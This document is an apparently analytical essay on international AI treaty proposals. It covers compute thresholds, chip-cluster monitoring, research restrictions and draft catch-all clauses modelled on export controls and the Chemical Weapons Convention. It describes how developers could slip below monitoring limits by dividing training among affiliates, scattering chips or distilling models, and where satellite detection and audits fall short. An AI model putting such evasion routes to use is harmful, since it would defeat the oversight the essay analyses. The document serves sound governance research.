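The chip rules are meant to make large secret training runs impractical. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Owners may keep smaller sets elsewhere, but only if they don't network them into a larger cluster, move them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

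Governments also must not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the rule. This resembles the American ban on structuring orders, and somebody would likewise have to show why an owner put 15 chips in each of two buildings.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. They conclude that unmonitored chips could reach the lower limit but that reaching the upper one would be impractical. At the same speed, the chips would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ in 73 days. The chip rule therefore protects much less against forbidden changes to an old model than against training a forbidden new one.

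The unresolved question of whether to count runs separately makes this worse. Over a year, the same 16 chips could carry out about 55 runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations each. If each run counts separately, the owner could post-train an open model with about 5 × 10²³ operations, five times the post-training limit, without reporting any of them.

The American data-centre limit allows about 47 times as much computing power as the treaty's. On the same assumptions, a cluster at that limit would reach 10²⁴ operations in roughly 15 days. The American limit controls foreign customers' access to chips, while the treaty's is meant to expose any project that could matter.

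### Research that needs little compute

Article VIII applies at any amount of compute. It restricts research that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop it. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods designed to get around the limits. The technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

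A student who invented a training method that needs much less compute could therefore fall under the treaty, even working on a home computer and without coming near 10²² operations. The article works like the American nuclear rule, which names activities such as isotope separation and applies whether or not the operator intends to build a bomb. An inspector would have to prove only that the research was restricted, not that the student wanted to build superintelligence. That may still be hard, because "significantly" and "dramatically" leave much to the technical body's judgement.

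The treaty's exemption for training below 10²² operations depends on this article's restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need less than 10²² in about four years and two months. At the sixfold rate in the newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, that drop would take about two years and seven months. Without the restrictions on research, people could soon train systems that the treaty now bans, and do so without supervision.

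Enforcing the restrictions would mean interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number. They admit that a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware, which intelligence agencies could easily miss. Many people will also object to governments deciding what computer scientists may publish. The drafters share some of this discomfort and say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

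### Looking for a catch-all in the draft

Article I comes closest to a catch-all. It bars parties from developing, deploying or seeking to develop superintelligence "by any means", and requires them to prevent such work in their territory. It sets no compute figure, so a project that deliberately pursued superintelligence through runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations would violate it.

Article IV, however, lets anyone conduct runs below 10²² "without oversight or approval". It can be read consistently with Article I if a small run needs no permission but can still be unlawful because of its purpose. In practice, this gives the government very few ways to enforce the prohibition. The developer has no duty to declare its purpose, a company that rents out a few chips has no duty to report a suspicious customer, and no official has an express power to require approval for a particular small run. A catch-all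 export control places a duty on the seller before the goods leave, whereas Article I contains only the prohibition.

Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". The phrase "as described in this Agreement" ties this broader-sounding ban to the other articles, including the one that leaves small runs unrestricted.

Another provision, in Article II, resembles a catch-all but does not cover training runs below the limits. It says that development shall be "assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence if the work lacks authorisation and also breaks the training limits. This would make it easier to punish a run above the limits, because inspectors would not have to prove intent.

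Article X gives inspectors broader powers. A government with credible information about dangerous AI activities can request an inspection of any suspected site, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. These activities include restricted research, so a site can be inspected even if it has no large cluster. But the United States and China must both agree to every inspection, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year. The procedure therefore suits a few serious suspicions, but it couldn't replace the thousands of routine judgements that exporters make about their customers.

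Article XII goes furthest, allowing a government to take "Protective Actions", from sabotage to military strikes, if there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of Article I or several other articles. The draft calls these actions a last resort. They could apply to a project below every compute limit, but they are a poor substitute for asking a data centre's owner to apply for a licence.

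The draft's fastest remedy is to change the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change them immediately for 30 days, and the change lasts longer only if the United States and China agree. An official who learned of one dangerous project at 8 × 10²¹ operations could bring it under supervision by lowering the monitored limit, but everyone else's runs above the new limit would then need approval too.

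### Other drafts and their lines

*How to Catch a GPU*, a study by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, compares the limits in several proposals. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, three proposals from 2025 set compute figures: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. To convert limits on speed into numbers of H100s, this section counts each chip as performing just under 10¹⁵ operations a second.

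| Draft | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware licensed or monitored above | Hardware banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² | 16 H100s | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

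The drafts would treat ordinary models very differently. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban a new training run of that size, while the other three would neither ban it nor require a licence for it on the basis of compute. In each draft that has both a ban and a lower threshold, the lower threshold is a hundredth of the one for the ban.

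The draft treaty by Miotti and colleagues has a provision that the other drafts lack. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it requires an "Application License" for changes that make a model more capable, with no minimum amount of compute. This would cover fine-tuning that used little compute but added a dangerous skill. Its weakness is that somebody must decide whether a change has made the model more capable, and the developer may not know until after making the change.

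Two of the drafts, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Miotti and colleagues, would also require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, much as exporters check their buyers. The comparison of the drafts doesn't list this duty for the one by Scher and colleagues, which is consistent with that draft's reliance on inspectors.

A low compute threshold is only useful if officials can find the people below it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can mostly find data centres with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. They rely on a test in which a computer program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

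The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find is more than 600 times the size of the 16-chip threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to locate, and they rely on sales records, whistleblowers and police work to find them. Intelligence agencies may also be better at finding clusters than public research suggests. Even so, a licence requirement at 16 chips would depend heavily on owners coming forward, much as catch-all export controls depend on honest exporters.

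### One model under each rule

Suppose an honest company distils a general assistant from a large model. Training the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The assistant took 5 × 10²⁴ and cost about $7 million to train. The company sells the assistant in Europe and America and has no connection with weapons or China.

| Rule | What activates it | Does it cover the student? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 51(1)(b) | Official designation | Yes, if the Commission designates it |
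| California's law | Counting rule | Probably not, because the teacher's operations don't count |
| New York's text of June 2025 | Counting rule | Yes, but the company has no duties unless it has spent over $100 million on such models |
| American end-use controls | Knowledge of a prohibited end use | No |
| American individual notice | Official notice about particular exports | No, unless the company's work involves an export that BIS names |
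| November 2026 data-centre rule | Knowledge that a data centre serves certain customers above a capacity limit | No |
| Training limits of Scher and colleagues | Strict limit, with a lower monitoring line | Yes, as a banned run |
| Research restrictions of Scher and colleagues | The kind of research | Only if the company develops a restricted method |
| Application licence of Miotti and colleagues | A gain in capability | Unclear, because the student is a new model and not a modified one |

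If the company could make an equally good student with 8 × 10²¹ operations, the training would cost about $11,000. The student would fall below New York's $5 million floor and the Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the company could train it without telling anyone if it used no restricted research. The American end-use controls could still apply to a chip seller who knew that a customer wanted the same kind of model for a weapons programme.

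## How a below-threshold clause could be written

An AI company can distil a strong model while staying below every compute threshold, and without telling anyone what the model is for. A treaty could address this with a clause modelled on catch-all export controls. Its drafters would have to do more than replace "items" with "training runs" in paragraph 5 of the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, because several of the paragraph's terms have no obvious counterpart in AI.

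### From pumps to training runs

| Nuclear catch-all control | Closest equivalent in an AI treaty | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted item | A training run below the compute trigger | The model doesn't exist yet |
| Prohibited end use | A dangerous capability, or an attempt to avoid the trigger | An ordinary purpose can produce a dangerous model |
| Exporter | The developer | It judges its own plans, not a customer's |
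| Exporter's suppliers | Chip sellers and cloud providers, which rent out computing power | They still judge a customer |
| Licence | Approval to start training, continue it or release the model | Nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded |

The clause makes more sense if the unlisted item is the training run, because applying it to the finished model would often be too late. Customs can hold a crate of pumps at the airport while officials decide, but a developer can publish a model the day it is ready. The drawback of applying the clause to the training run is that somebody must judge the model before it is built.

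The prohibited end use is the hardest term to replace, because most compute thresholds are not tied to a prohibited purpose. A clause for models below the threshold therefore has to specify the danger that the threshold is a proxy for.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. A drafter who wants to cover models trained below the compute threshold faces the same problem.

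The licence requirement is easier to adapt to an AI treaty. The treaty could require the developer to get approval before it trains, or only to report the project and wait for an answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a government power to block risky training. Either way, the drafters should set a deadline for the official reply, which the EU's rule for aware exporters lacks. A university might be able to wait thirty days, but a six-month wait could outlast the grant that pays for the project.

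### Judging one's own purpose

A rule about purpose is easy for an honest AI developer to follow, because the developer knows why it is training a model even though it has to guess what the model will be able to do. A pump maker, by contrast, knows what its pump can do but has to guess what the customer wants it for.

Dishonest developers are a bigger problem for an AI treaty than dishonest buyers are for export controls. Export controls work partly because weapons programmes have to buy goods from independent manufacturers, and many manufacturers refused to sell to Henk Slebos once officials had warned them about him. If the duty to apply for a licence falls only on the developer, the treaty relies on dishonest developers to disclose their own projects. Employees could still report a project, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

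Governments would have a similar conflict of interest. The Dutch authorities had no stake in the success of Pakistan's centrifuges, but under an AI treaty, a government would often be making decisions about a company it wanted to succeed or about its own military laboratory.

Chip sellers and cloud providers could restore some independence, because they would be judging somebody else's project. They know the customer's name, who pays, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but they may not know what the chips are computing.

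### The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule about purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines lists of chemicals with a rule about purpose, called the general purpose criterion. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The treaty has 193 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*.

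The article defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of who makes it or how. The permitted purposes are also broad and include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement and military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine to treat water, but the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if its owner intended to gas people with it.

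The criterion also requires that "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that tests gas masks could justify a few grams of nerve agent but not ten tonnes. An inspector can therefore compare the laboratory's stated purpose with its stock, even without knowing what the director intends.

The criterion reverses the default of a catch-all export control. An exporter may ship an unlisted pump unless something links it to a prohibited use, whereas the convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

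The convention also has three lists, called schedules, that identify chemicals for verification through declarations and inspections. The Arms Control Association describes Schedule 1, the strictest, as a list of chemicals with few or no known uses apart from chemical warfare. A chemical on no schedule can still be a weapon, but its owner has fewer routine reports to make.

An AI treaty could likewise use a compute trigger to decide which projects report routinely, and a broader rule to decide which are unlawful or need approval. But copying the nuclear criterion exactly would make the rule too weak, because "other peaceful purposes" would cover nearly every commercial model, including one that turned out to be very good at breaking into computer systems.

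### Novichoks before and after their listing

The poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 tested the convention's two-part design. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union reportedly developed. No schedule listed it, but the general purpose criterion still covered it because it was a toxic chemical used to harm people, which is not a permitted purpose.

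The members then changed the list, as Kelle (2022) describes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal joint proposal on 16 October 2018, and the OPCW's Executive Council backed it in January 2019. Russia objected in April, after its rival proposals had failed, so the question went to the full conference of members. In November, the conference adopted the joint proposal and most of Russia's.

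The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). From that day, members had to notify the OPCW when they transferred the newly listed chemicals to one another. A country planning a new facility to use them for a permitted purpose, such as medical research, had to declare the facility at least 180 days before it opened. The listing made secret work easier to detect, but poisoning somebody with a novichok was already just as unlawful in 2018.

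The change took 600 days from proposal to entry into force. If the compute needed for a given AI result falls sixfold a year, it would fall about nineteenfold in that time. Even at threefold a year, it would fall about sixfold. An AI treaty whose list took this long to amend would need another way to cover new cases in the meantime.

Lengthening the list didn't complete it either. Kelle estimates that the chemical families in the joint proposal covered about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some variants. Russia complained that some of these might not be very toxic. Yet in August 2020, weeks after the listing took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok nerve agent, one that was on no schedule. It combined features of several chemicals the members had just added. The list was probably both too broad and too narrow, as a lower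 compute trigger could be.

A detailed list can also spread dangerous knowledge. During the talks, states worried that information about the new agents would help others make them. An AI treaty that listed the most efficient ways to train a dangerous model could have the same effect, while a rule about purpose or capability would reveal much less.

The criterion works poorly when a government denies the accusation. Russia rejected Britain's claims over Salisbury. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members used the convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about Navalny. Kelle writes that Russia's long reply didn't address their concerns. The members could have demanded a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for checking compliance, but had not done so when Kelle wrote. Kelle recommends that the members reaffirm the criterion and make clear that it covers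 more than war between states.

Disputes like this are one reason to prefer numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and argue that such limits prevent disputes over what a treaty's words mean. Governments can still disagree about the measurements, but they agree on what to measure.

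### Four projects for testing a clause

Consider a treaty that requires an international agency's approval for any training run above 10²⁵ operations. An annex lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into well-defended computer systems. It also names reference models, which developers had trained above the trigger before the treaty. Four projects stay below the figure:

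- A university downloads OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁰ operations to summarise hospital laboratory reports. The work adds 0.004 per cent to the model's original training and costs less than $300 at the rental price assumed earlier.
- Three affiliates with the same owner take turns training one model, using 4 × 10²⁴ operations each. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, but the treaty counts each company separately.
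- A company distils an assistant with 2 × 10²⁴ operations from a teacher model that took 3 × 10²⁵ and predates the treaty.
- Another company trains an efficient model at a single site with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and keeps accurate records.

Assume that the last three models turn out to match the reference models at breaking into computer systems, though no developer set out to build a hacking tool. A good clause would cover those three but not the university. The three clauses below are the author's own illustrations and don't come from any treaty or published draft.

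### A clause based on purpose

> A developer must obtain approval for training below the trigger if it intends the model to have a listed capability or has divided the training to stay below the trigger. Inspectors may infer the developer's intent from data, methods or computing power that do not fit its stated purpose.

The last sentence is based on the convention's test of types and quantities. If a company declares a model for hospital reports but trains it on thousands of examples of malicious software, inspectors can conclude that the model has another purpose.

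This clause handles the university correctly, since its purpose is harmless and its data fit that purpose. A computer-security department that wanted to train a model to find software weaknesses, so that software makers could fix them, would intend a listed capability for a good reason. It would have to apply, and the agency could approve the project. Drafters could instead exempt protective work, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but thieves could then steal a model that no official had reviewed.

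The clause covers the affiliates if somebody can prove that they divided the work to stay below the threshold. An email from the owner about staying under 10²⁵ operations would be enough. Without one, the owner might say that they divided the work because each affiliate had spare chips at a different time. A rule that counts the affiliates' operations together would remove the need to prove why they divided the work.

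The clause says "divided" rather than "arranged" because a clause covering anyone who had "arranged" training to stay below the trigger would also cover a company that built a smaller, weaker model to avoid the paperwork, even though this is presumably what the regulator wanted.

The distilled model and the efficient model both fall outside the clause, because their developers wanted good assistants and didn't divide anything. The models' hacking skill came with general programming skill. This is a serious gap, because developers who seek profit are surely more common than developers who seek a weapon. Scher and colleagues notice the same weakness in the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but doesn't stop anyone from making one by accident. They want their own agreement to prevent accidents too.

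A purpose clause is also easy to evade with careful paperwork. Westover and Sheffield wanted to define work that advances AI capabilities in a way that reasonable experts would largely agree on, even if they disagreed about how useful a particular activity was. Experts are unlikely to agree about a company's private intention if the company writes "general assistant" in every document.

### A clause based on expected capability

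> A developer must obtain approval for training below the trigger if a competent developer with the same information would expect the model to perform as well as a reference model on the agency's tests for any listed capability. The duty applies as soon as that expectation becomes reasonable, including during training.

California's legislature considered a similar clause. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes an earlier draft of Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill. The draft would have covered a model trained with enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final bill, which the governor vetoed, instead used fixed figures for compute and cost.

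The distilled model is the easiest to judge under this clause. Its teacher already exists, so the company can test the teacher for hacking skill and estimate how much of it the student will learn. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's rough rule for models that reuse an earlier one, regulators would allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold, so the student's 2 × 10²⁴ operations could count as 2 × 10²⁵, twice the trigger.

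The efficient model is a harder case. Its developer can estimate pretraining loss from smaller experiments, and Kaplan writes that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which may be where the model learns to break into systems. A developer could honestly expect in March that the model will be safe, then find in June that it is dangerous. The clause therefore also covers the training period, and the developer would have to stop training and apply for permission once the test results changed.

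The phrase "with the same information" is fair to small developers, but it gives them a reason to skip the forecasting experiments, since a company with less information has less reason to expect anything. This is the same self-blinding as the exporter's, and a lawyer could argue that the wording permits it. The treaty would need to require tests at set points, perhaps each time the compute used on a model doubles.

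Whether the clause covers the affiliates depends on what "the model" means. The first affiliate produces a half-trained model that may fail every test, so it could say that it expected nothing dangerous. The last affiliate can't easily say that, because it receives a nearly finished model. The clause would probably cover the project, but only after most of the training was over. Adding "alone or together with planned further training" would cover the first affiliate too.

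The clause could cover too much. If gpt-oss-120B already performs as well as a reference model on one of the tests, the university must expect its fine-tuned copy to do so too, and so needs approval for a $300 project about laboratory reports. The drafters could fix this by covering only capabilities that the starting model lacks or that the training would substantially improve.

A rule based on the amount of fine-tuning would also spare the university. Pistillo and Villalobos find that fine-tuning raises a language model's general performance by about 2 per cent once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original training compute, and they recommend counting it above 15 per cent. But they also show that much smaller amounts can greatly improve narrow skills such as mathematics. Somebody could presumably improve a narrow dangerous skill with as little compute, so the percentage rule would exempt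 some of the projects that matter most.

Even good forecasts would produce many needless applications, because dangerous projects are likely to be rare. Suppose developers plan 1,000 runs a year below the trigger, and 20 of them would produce a model with a listed capability. Suppose also that forecasts identify 80 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. All these figures are invented. Developers would then apply for

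20 × 0.80 = 16 dangerous runs and 980 × 0.05 = 49 harmless ones,

so three-quarters of the applications would be unnecessary, and four dangerous runs would go ahead without approval.

A lower limit on compute would help. If it exempted 700 of the harmless runs and one of the dangerous ones, developers would apply for about 15 dangerous runs and 14 harmless ones. Westover and Sheffield accept a similar trade-off when they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a lower limit. Its definition of a weapons production facility covers some plants that make unlisted chemicals but excludes plants that can make less than a tonne a year. The drawback is that the limit becomes a second trigger, and the clause would miss any dangerous activity below it.

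### A clause based on designation

> The agency may require approval for a named project or model below the trigger if the agency has reasonable grounds to believe that the model has or will have a listed capability, or that the project is part of a larger one that exceeds the trigger. The requirement begins when the developer receives written notice with reasons, and ends after twelve months unless the agency renews it.

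This clause is close to the government notice in export control and to the European Commission's power to designate models under the AI Act. A developer who receives no notice has no duty, so the clause is much easier to follow than the other two. The wording makes the duty depend on receipt of the notice because Dutch prosecutors lost part of their case against Slebos's employee over a misaddressed letter. It also requires reasons so that a developer can correct a mistake, although giving them may be awkward when the evidence comes from an intelligence service.

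The university would almost certainly never receive a notice. If the agency sent one by mistake, the error would harm only one project, whereas a badly worded general rule could burden every university.

The other three projects qualify, but only after the agency finds out about them. It might learn of the affiliates from an employee, or from a cloud provider that noticed one owner paying three bills. It would probably hear about the distilled model and the efficient one when their developers announced them. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, the agency can still use a notice to prevent further training or make the developer restrict access. A notice achieves very little if the developer has already released the model for download.

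The agency would find more projects in time if developers had to report smaller runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for evaluations of models trained in its monitored range. An agency could learn from the results that a new method was producing stronger models than expected, then send notices to other developers who used the method.

The agency's independence matters as much as its information. In the same draft, the United States and China could each veto any decision by the technical body. Adding a designation clause to that structure would let either country block a notice to one of its own companies.

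### The results side by side

| Project | Purpose clause | Expected-capability clause | Designation clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| University fine-tuning (should be free) | Leaves it alone | Covers it wrongly if the starting model already matches a reference model | Leaves it alone, unless the agency makes a mistake |
| Training divided among affiliates | Covers it if inspectors can prove the reason for dividing it | Covers it, perhaps only at the last stage | Covers it once the agency connects the affiliates |
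| Distilled model | Misses it | Covers it before training | Covers it after notice, perhaps too late |
| Efficient model at 5 × 10²⁴ | Misses it | Covers it when the developer can foresee the result | Covers it after notice, perhaps too late |

### What chip sellers and cloud providers could do

All three clauses place the main duty on the developer. A treaty could also place a duty on the companies that supply the computing power, though some of the clauses would suit those companies better than others.

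Under the purpose clause, a cloud provider could report a customer who asked to spread one job over several accounts, or who claimed to be a hospital and rented 500 chips for a month. As in export law, the treaty would have to specify how much suspicion is enough.

A provider could do little to apply the expected-capability clause. It can estimate how many operations a customer has used, but it can't predict how well the model will break into computers, and it would have to read the customer's code and data even to try. Most customers would object to that, many of them for good reasons, such as protecting patient records. It would be fairer for the developer to make the forecast and the provider to confirm only the amount of compute.

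Designation would be simplest for providers. The agency could send the cloud provider a copy of its notice, and the provider would stop supplying the named project until the developer had approval. This would work even if the developer ignored its own copy. It wouldn't work against a developer that owned its chips, because the companies that sold the chips may have no further contact with the buyer.

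## Whether an AI treaty needs such a clause

Every version of a clause for training below the compute trigger has gaps, so governments need a good reason to include one at all. The case for it has five premises:

1. A compute trigger will miss some of the activity that governments want the treaty to cover.
2. Governments will revise the figure too slowly to keep up.
3. Rules that add up divided training, and lower thresholds for monitoring, will not close the gap.
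4. Governments could enforce a broader clause.
5. The clause's benefits would exceed its costs.

There is strong evidence that triggers miss capable models. It is more doubtful that a catch-all clause would be enforceable and worth the burden it imposes, and both depend on how broad the clause is. The argument is also incomplete, because the only alternatives it rules out are faster revision, better counting and closer monitoring. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the clause in favor of another remedy, such as duties on large developers.

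### What a trigger is for

Defenders of compute triggers accept that some capable models fall below them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and says that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, though other regulations partly deal with those. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the trigger as a filter that selects models for further scrutiny. A filter can be useful even if it misses some cases, just as screening people over fifty for a disease does some good even though younger people can have it.

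This is a good defence of a treaty that aims to keep the few strongest models under observation, since their developers will probably use a great deal of compute. But if the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, the defence is weak, because a single missed model may be enough to cause a disaster. The defence also depends on other rules to deal with the models below the trigger. Individual countries may have such rules, but there may be no international ones.

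### Faster revision and better counting

A treaty doesn't need a new round of ratification every time its compute figure goes out of date. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a compute threshold and a flexible structure that can adapt to new research. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets one official change the limits immediately, for 30 days. An agency with such powers could act much faster than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did over novichoks. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may take to act. An agency that already has the power to change the figure can avoid this legislative delay.

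But an agency can't act quickly if it doesn't know that its figure is out of date. Outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude models until Kaplan corrected them, so an agency that relied on public estimates could have set its trigger too high and seen no reason to lower it. It would often learn that a dangerous ability could be trained with less compute only when somebody had done it. Quick revision could therefore bring the second developer to do so under the treaty, but probably not the first.

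Counting compute more fully would close more of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so a simple total worked fairly well. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic (model-generated) data and further training in reasoning, and regulations often omit some of this compute. A treaty that counted all of it, and combined the totals of affiliated companies, would cover most divided training and many distilled models without anyone having to establish motives.

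It would not cover a developer that counts everything honestly and still stays below the trigger. A monitoring line at a hundredth of the trigger would cover that developer at first, but if training efficiency grew sixfold a year, the margin would last less than three years. The third premise is therefore true of efficient training but mostly false of deliberate evasion. Since a clause against bad intentions would add little to a good counting rule, a treaty should instead choose a clause that covers capable models however their developers built them.

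### Enforcement and cost

A broader clause would extend the treaty to the projects that inspectors find hardest to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling known sites, keeping new chips inside those sites, and finding hidden ones. As the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect finding hidden sites to become impractical first. They expect the other two tasks to remain workable, partly because very few companies can make advanced chips. They cite a count that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and they think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. If each of those chips matched an H100, they could form about 60,000 clusters of sixteen.

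Most developers of small models aren't hiding, however, because a company that has built a good, cheap assistant wants customers to hear about it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would need large investments in equipment.

Officials could also track the people with the necessary skills. *Article IX* of another draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, who then ran Amazon's research laboratory for artificial general intelligence. Luan estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous compute budget to develop a frontier model. Tracking so few people seems feasible, but many more can distil a smaller model from an existing one.

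The fourth premise therefore holds for companies that operate openly but mostly fails for secret projects. Even a prohibition that officials can rarely enforce has some value, because it settles whether a project was unlawful once the project is discovered. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention's general rule made the use of a novichok in Salisbury unlawful, even though the treaty did not list that agent at the time.

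The direct cost of a catch-all clause could be small. In the earlier invented example, developers planned 1,000 runs a year below the trigger and sought approval for 65 of them, 49 of which were harmless. If checking each run cost $5,000 and each application another $40,000, the total would be about $7.6 million a year. The clause would cover that cost if it prevented $1 billion of harm once every 130 years.

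Delay and abandoned research could do much more harm. Under *Article IV* of the same draft treaty, a training run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, and the only remedy is for the developer's government to appeal to the agency's director or executive council. A student whose grant is running out might choose another topic. A designation clause, which would apply only to projects the agency had named, would avoid most of this harm, so the fifth premise is much easier to defend for such a clause than for a general duty on every developer.

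### Other ways to close the gap

Many of the competing remedies come from the 2026 debate about "pacing" AI, which means controlling how soon developers reach a given level of capability.

A lower trigger is the simplest remedy, and Scher and colleagues propose the lowest one. It keeps the clarity of a numerical limit, but more people could break the rule, so it is more expensive to enforce. It also requires restricting research, as their draft does, because efficiency gains would otherwise undermine the lower limit too.

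Capability tests measure the danger more directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., August 2026) recommends that the US government measure frontier models with a combined index. The index would include some private tests so that companies couldn't prepare for them. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. By Kaplan's account, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

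The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that tests understate an AI agent's ability at cyber tasks when they cap the agent's compute at a modest level. An agency with a small testing budget might therefore clear a model that a well-funded criminal could use to hack a bank.

Placing duties on large developers would avoid the need to classify each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) favour this approach because rules that classify models by compute go out of date. A similar plan, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a handful of well-resourced developers file quarterly reports on the automation of AI research and disclose material changes within four business days.

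This approach suits a company like Anthropic, whose duties could continue even if every model it released fell below the trigger, but not a small firm with an unusually good method. ARI's plan also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it may have some of the problems of a compute trigger.

Registering computing clusters would show officials where the hardware is, but registration alone would reveal little about what anyone is training. A company could distil a dangerous model on a registered cluster. Rahman, who proposed registration as a defence against divided training, would combine it with inspections of suspicious sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests reports on how data centres use their chips, and an international agency to monitor national rules.

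Audits of compute use would provide some of that information. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) explains how auditors could check such figures. A company would log every job and classify it by purpose. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't advance AI capabilities.

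Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even at a company under strong pressure to cheat. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, the error is still large. By Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's spending, 6 per cent of one quarter's computing bill would pay for about four training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Audits can show that a company has changed its priorities, but they could easily miss a single training run.

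Some proposals combine several of these remedies. Amodei's November outline calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei rejects a complete pause, but Lifland and colleagues would accept one as a stopgap.

The remedies differ most in how they treat an efficient model from a leading company and the same model from a small newcomer:

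| Remedy | Leading company | Small newcomer | Hidden project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trigger | Covers models above the new figure | Covers models above the new figure | Makes large enough runs unlawful, if officials find them |
| Capability tests | Cover a model once there is something to test | Work only if newcomers must submit models | Miss it |
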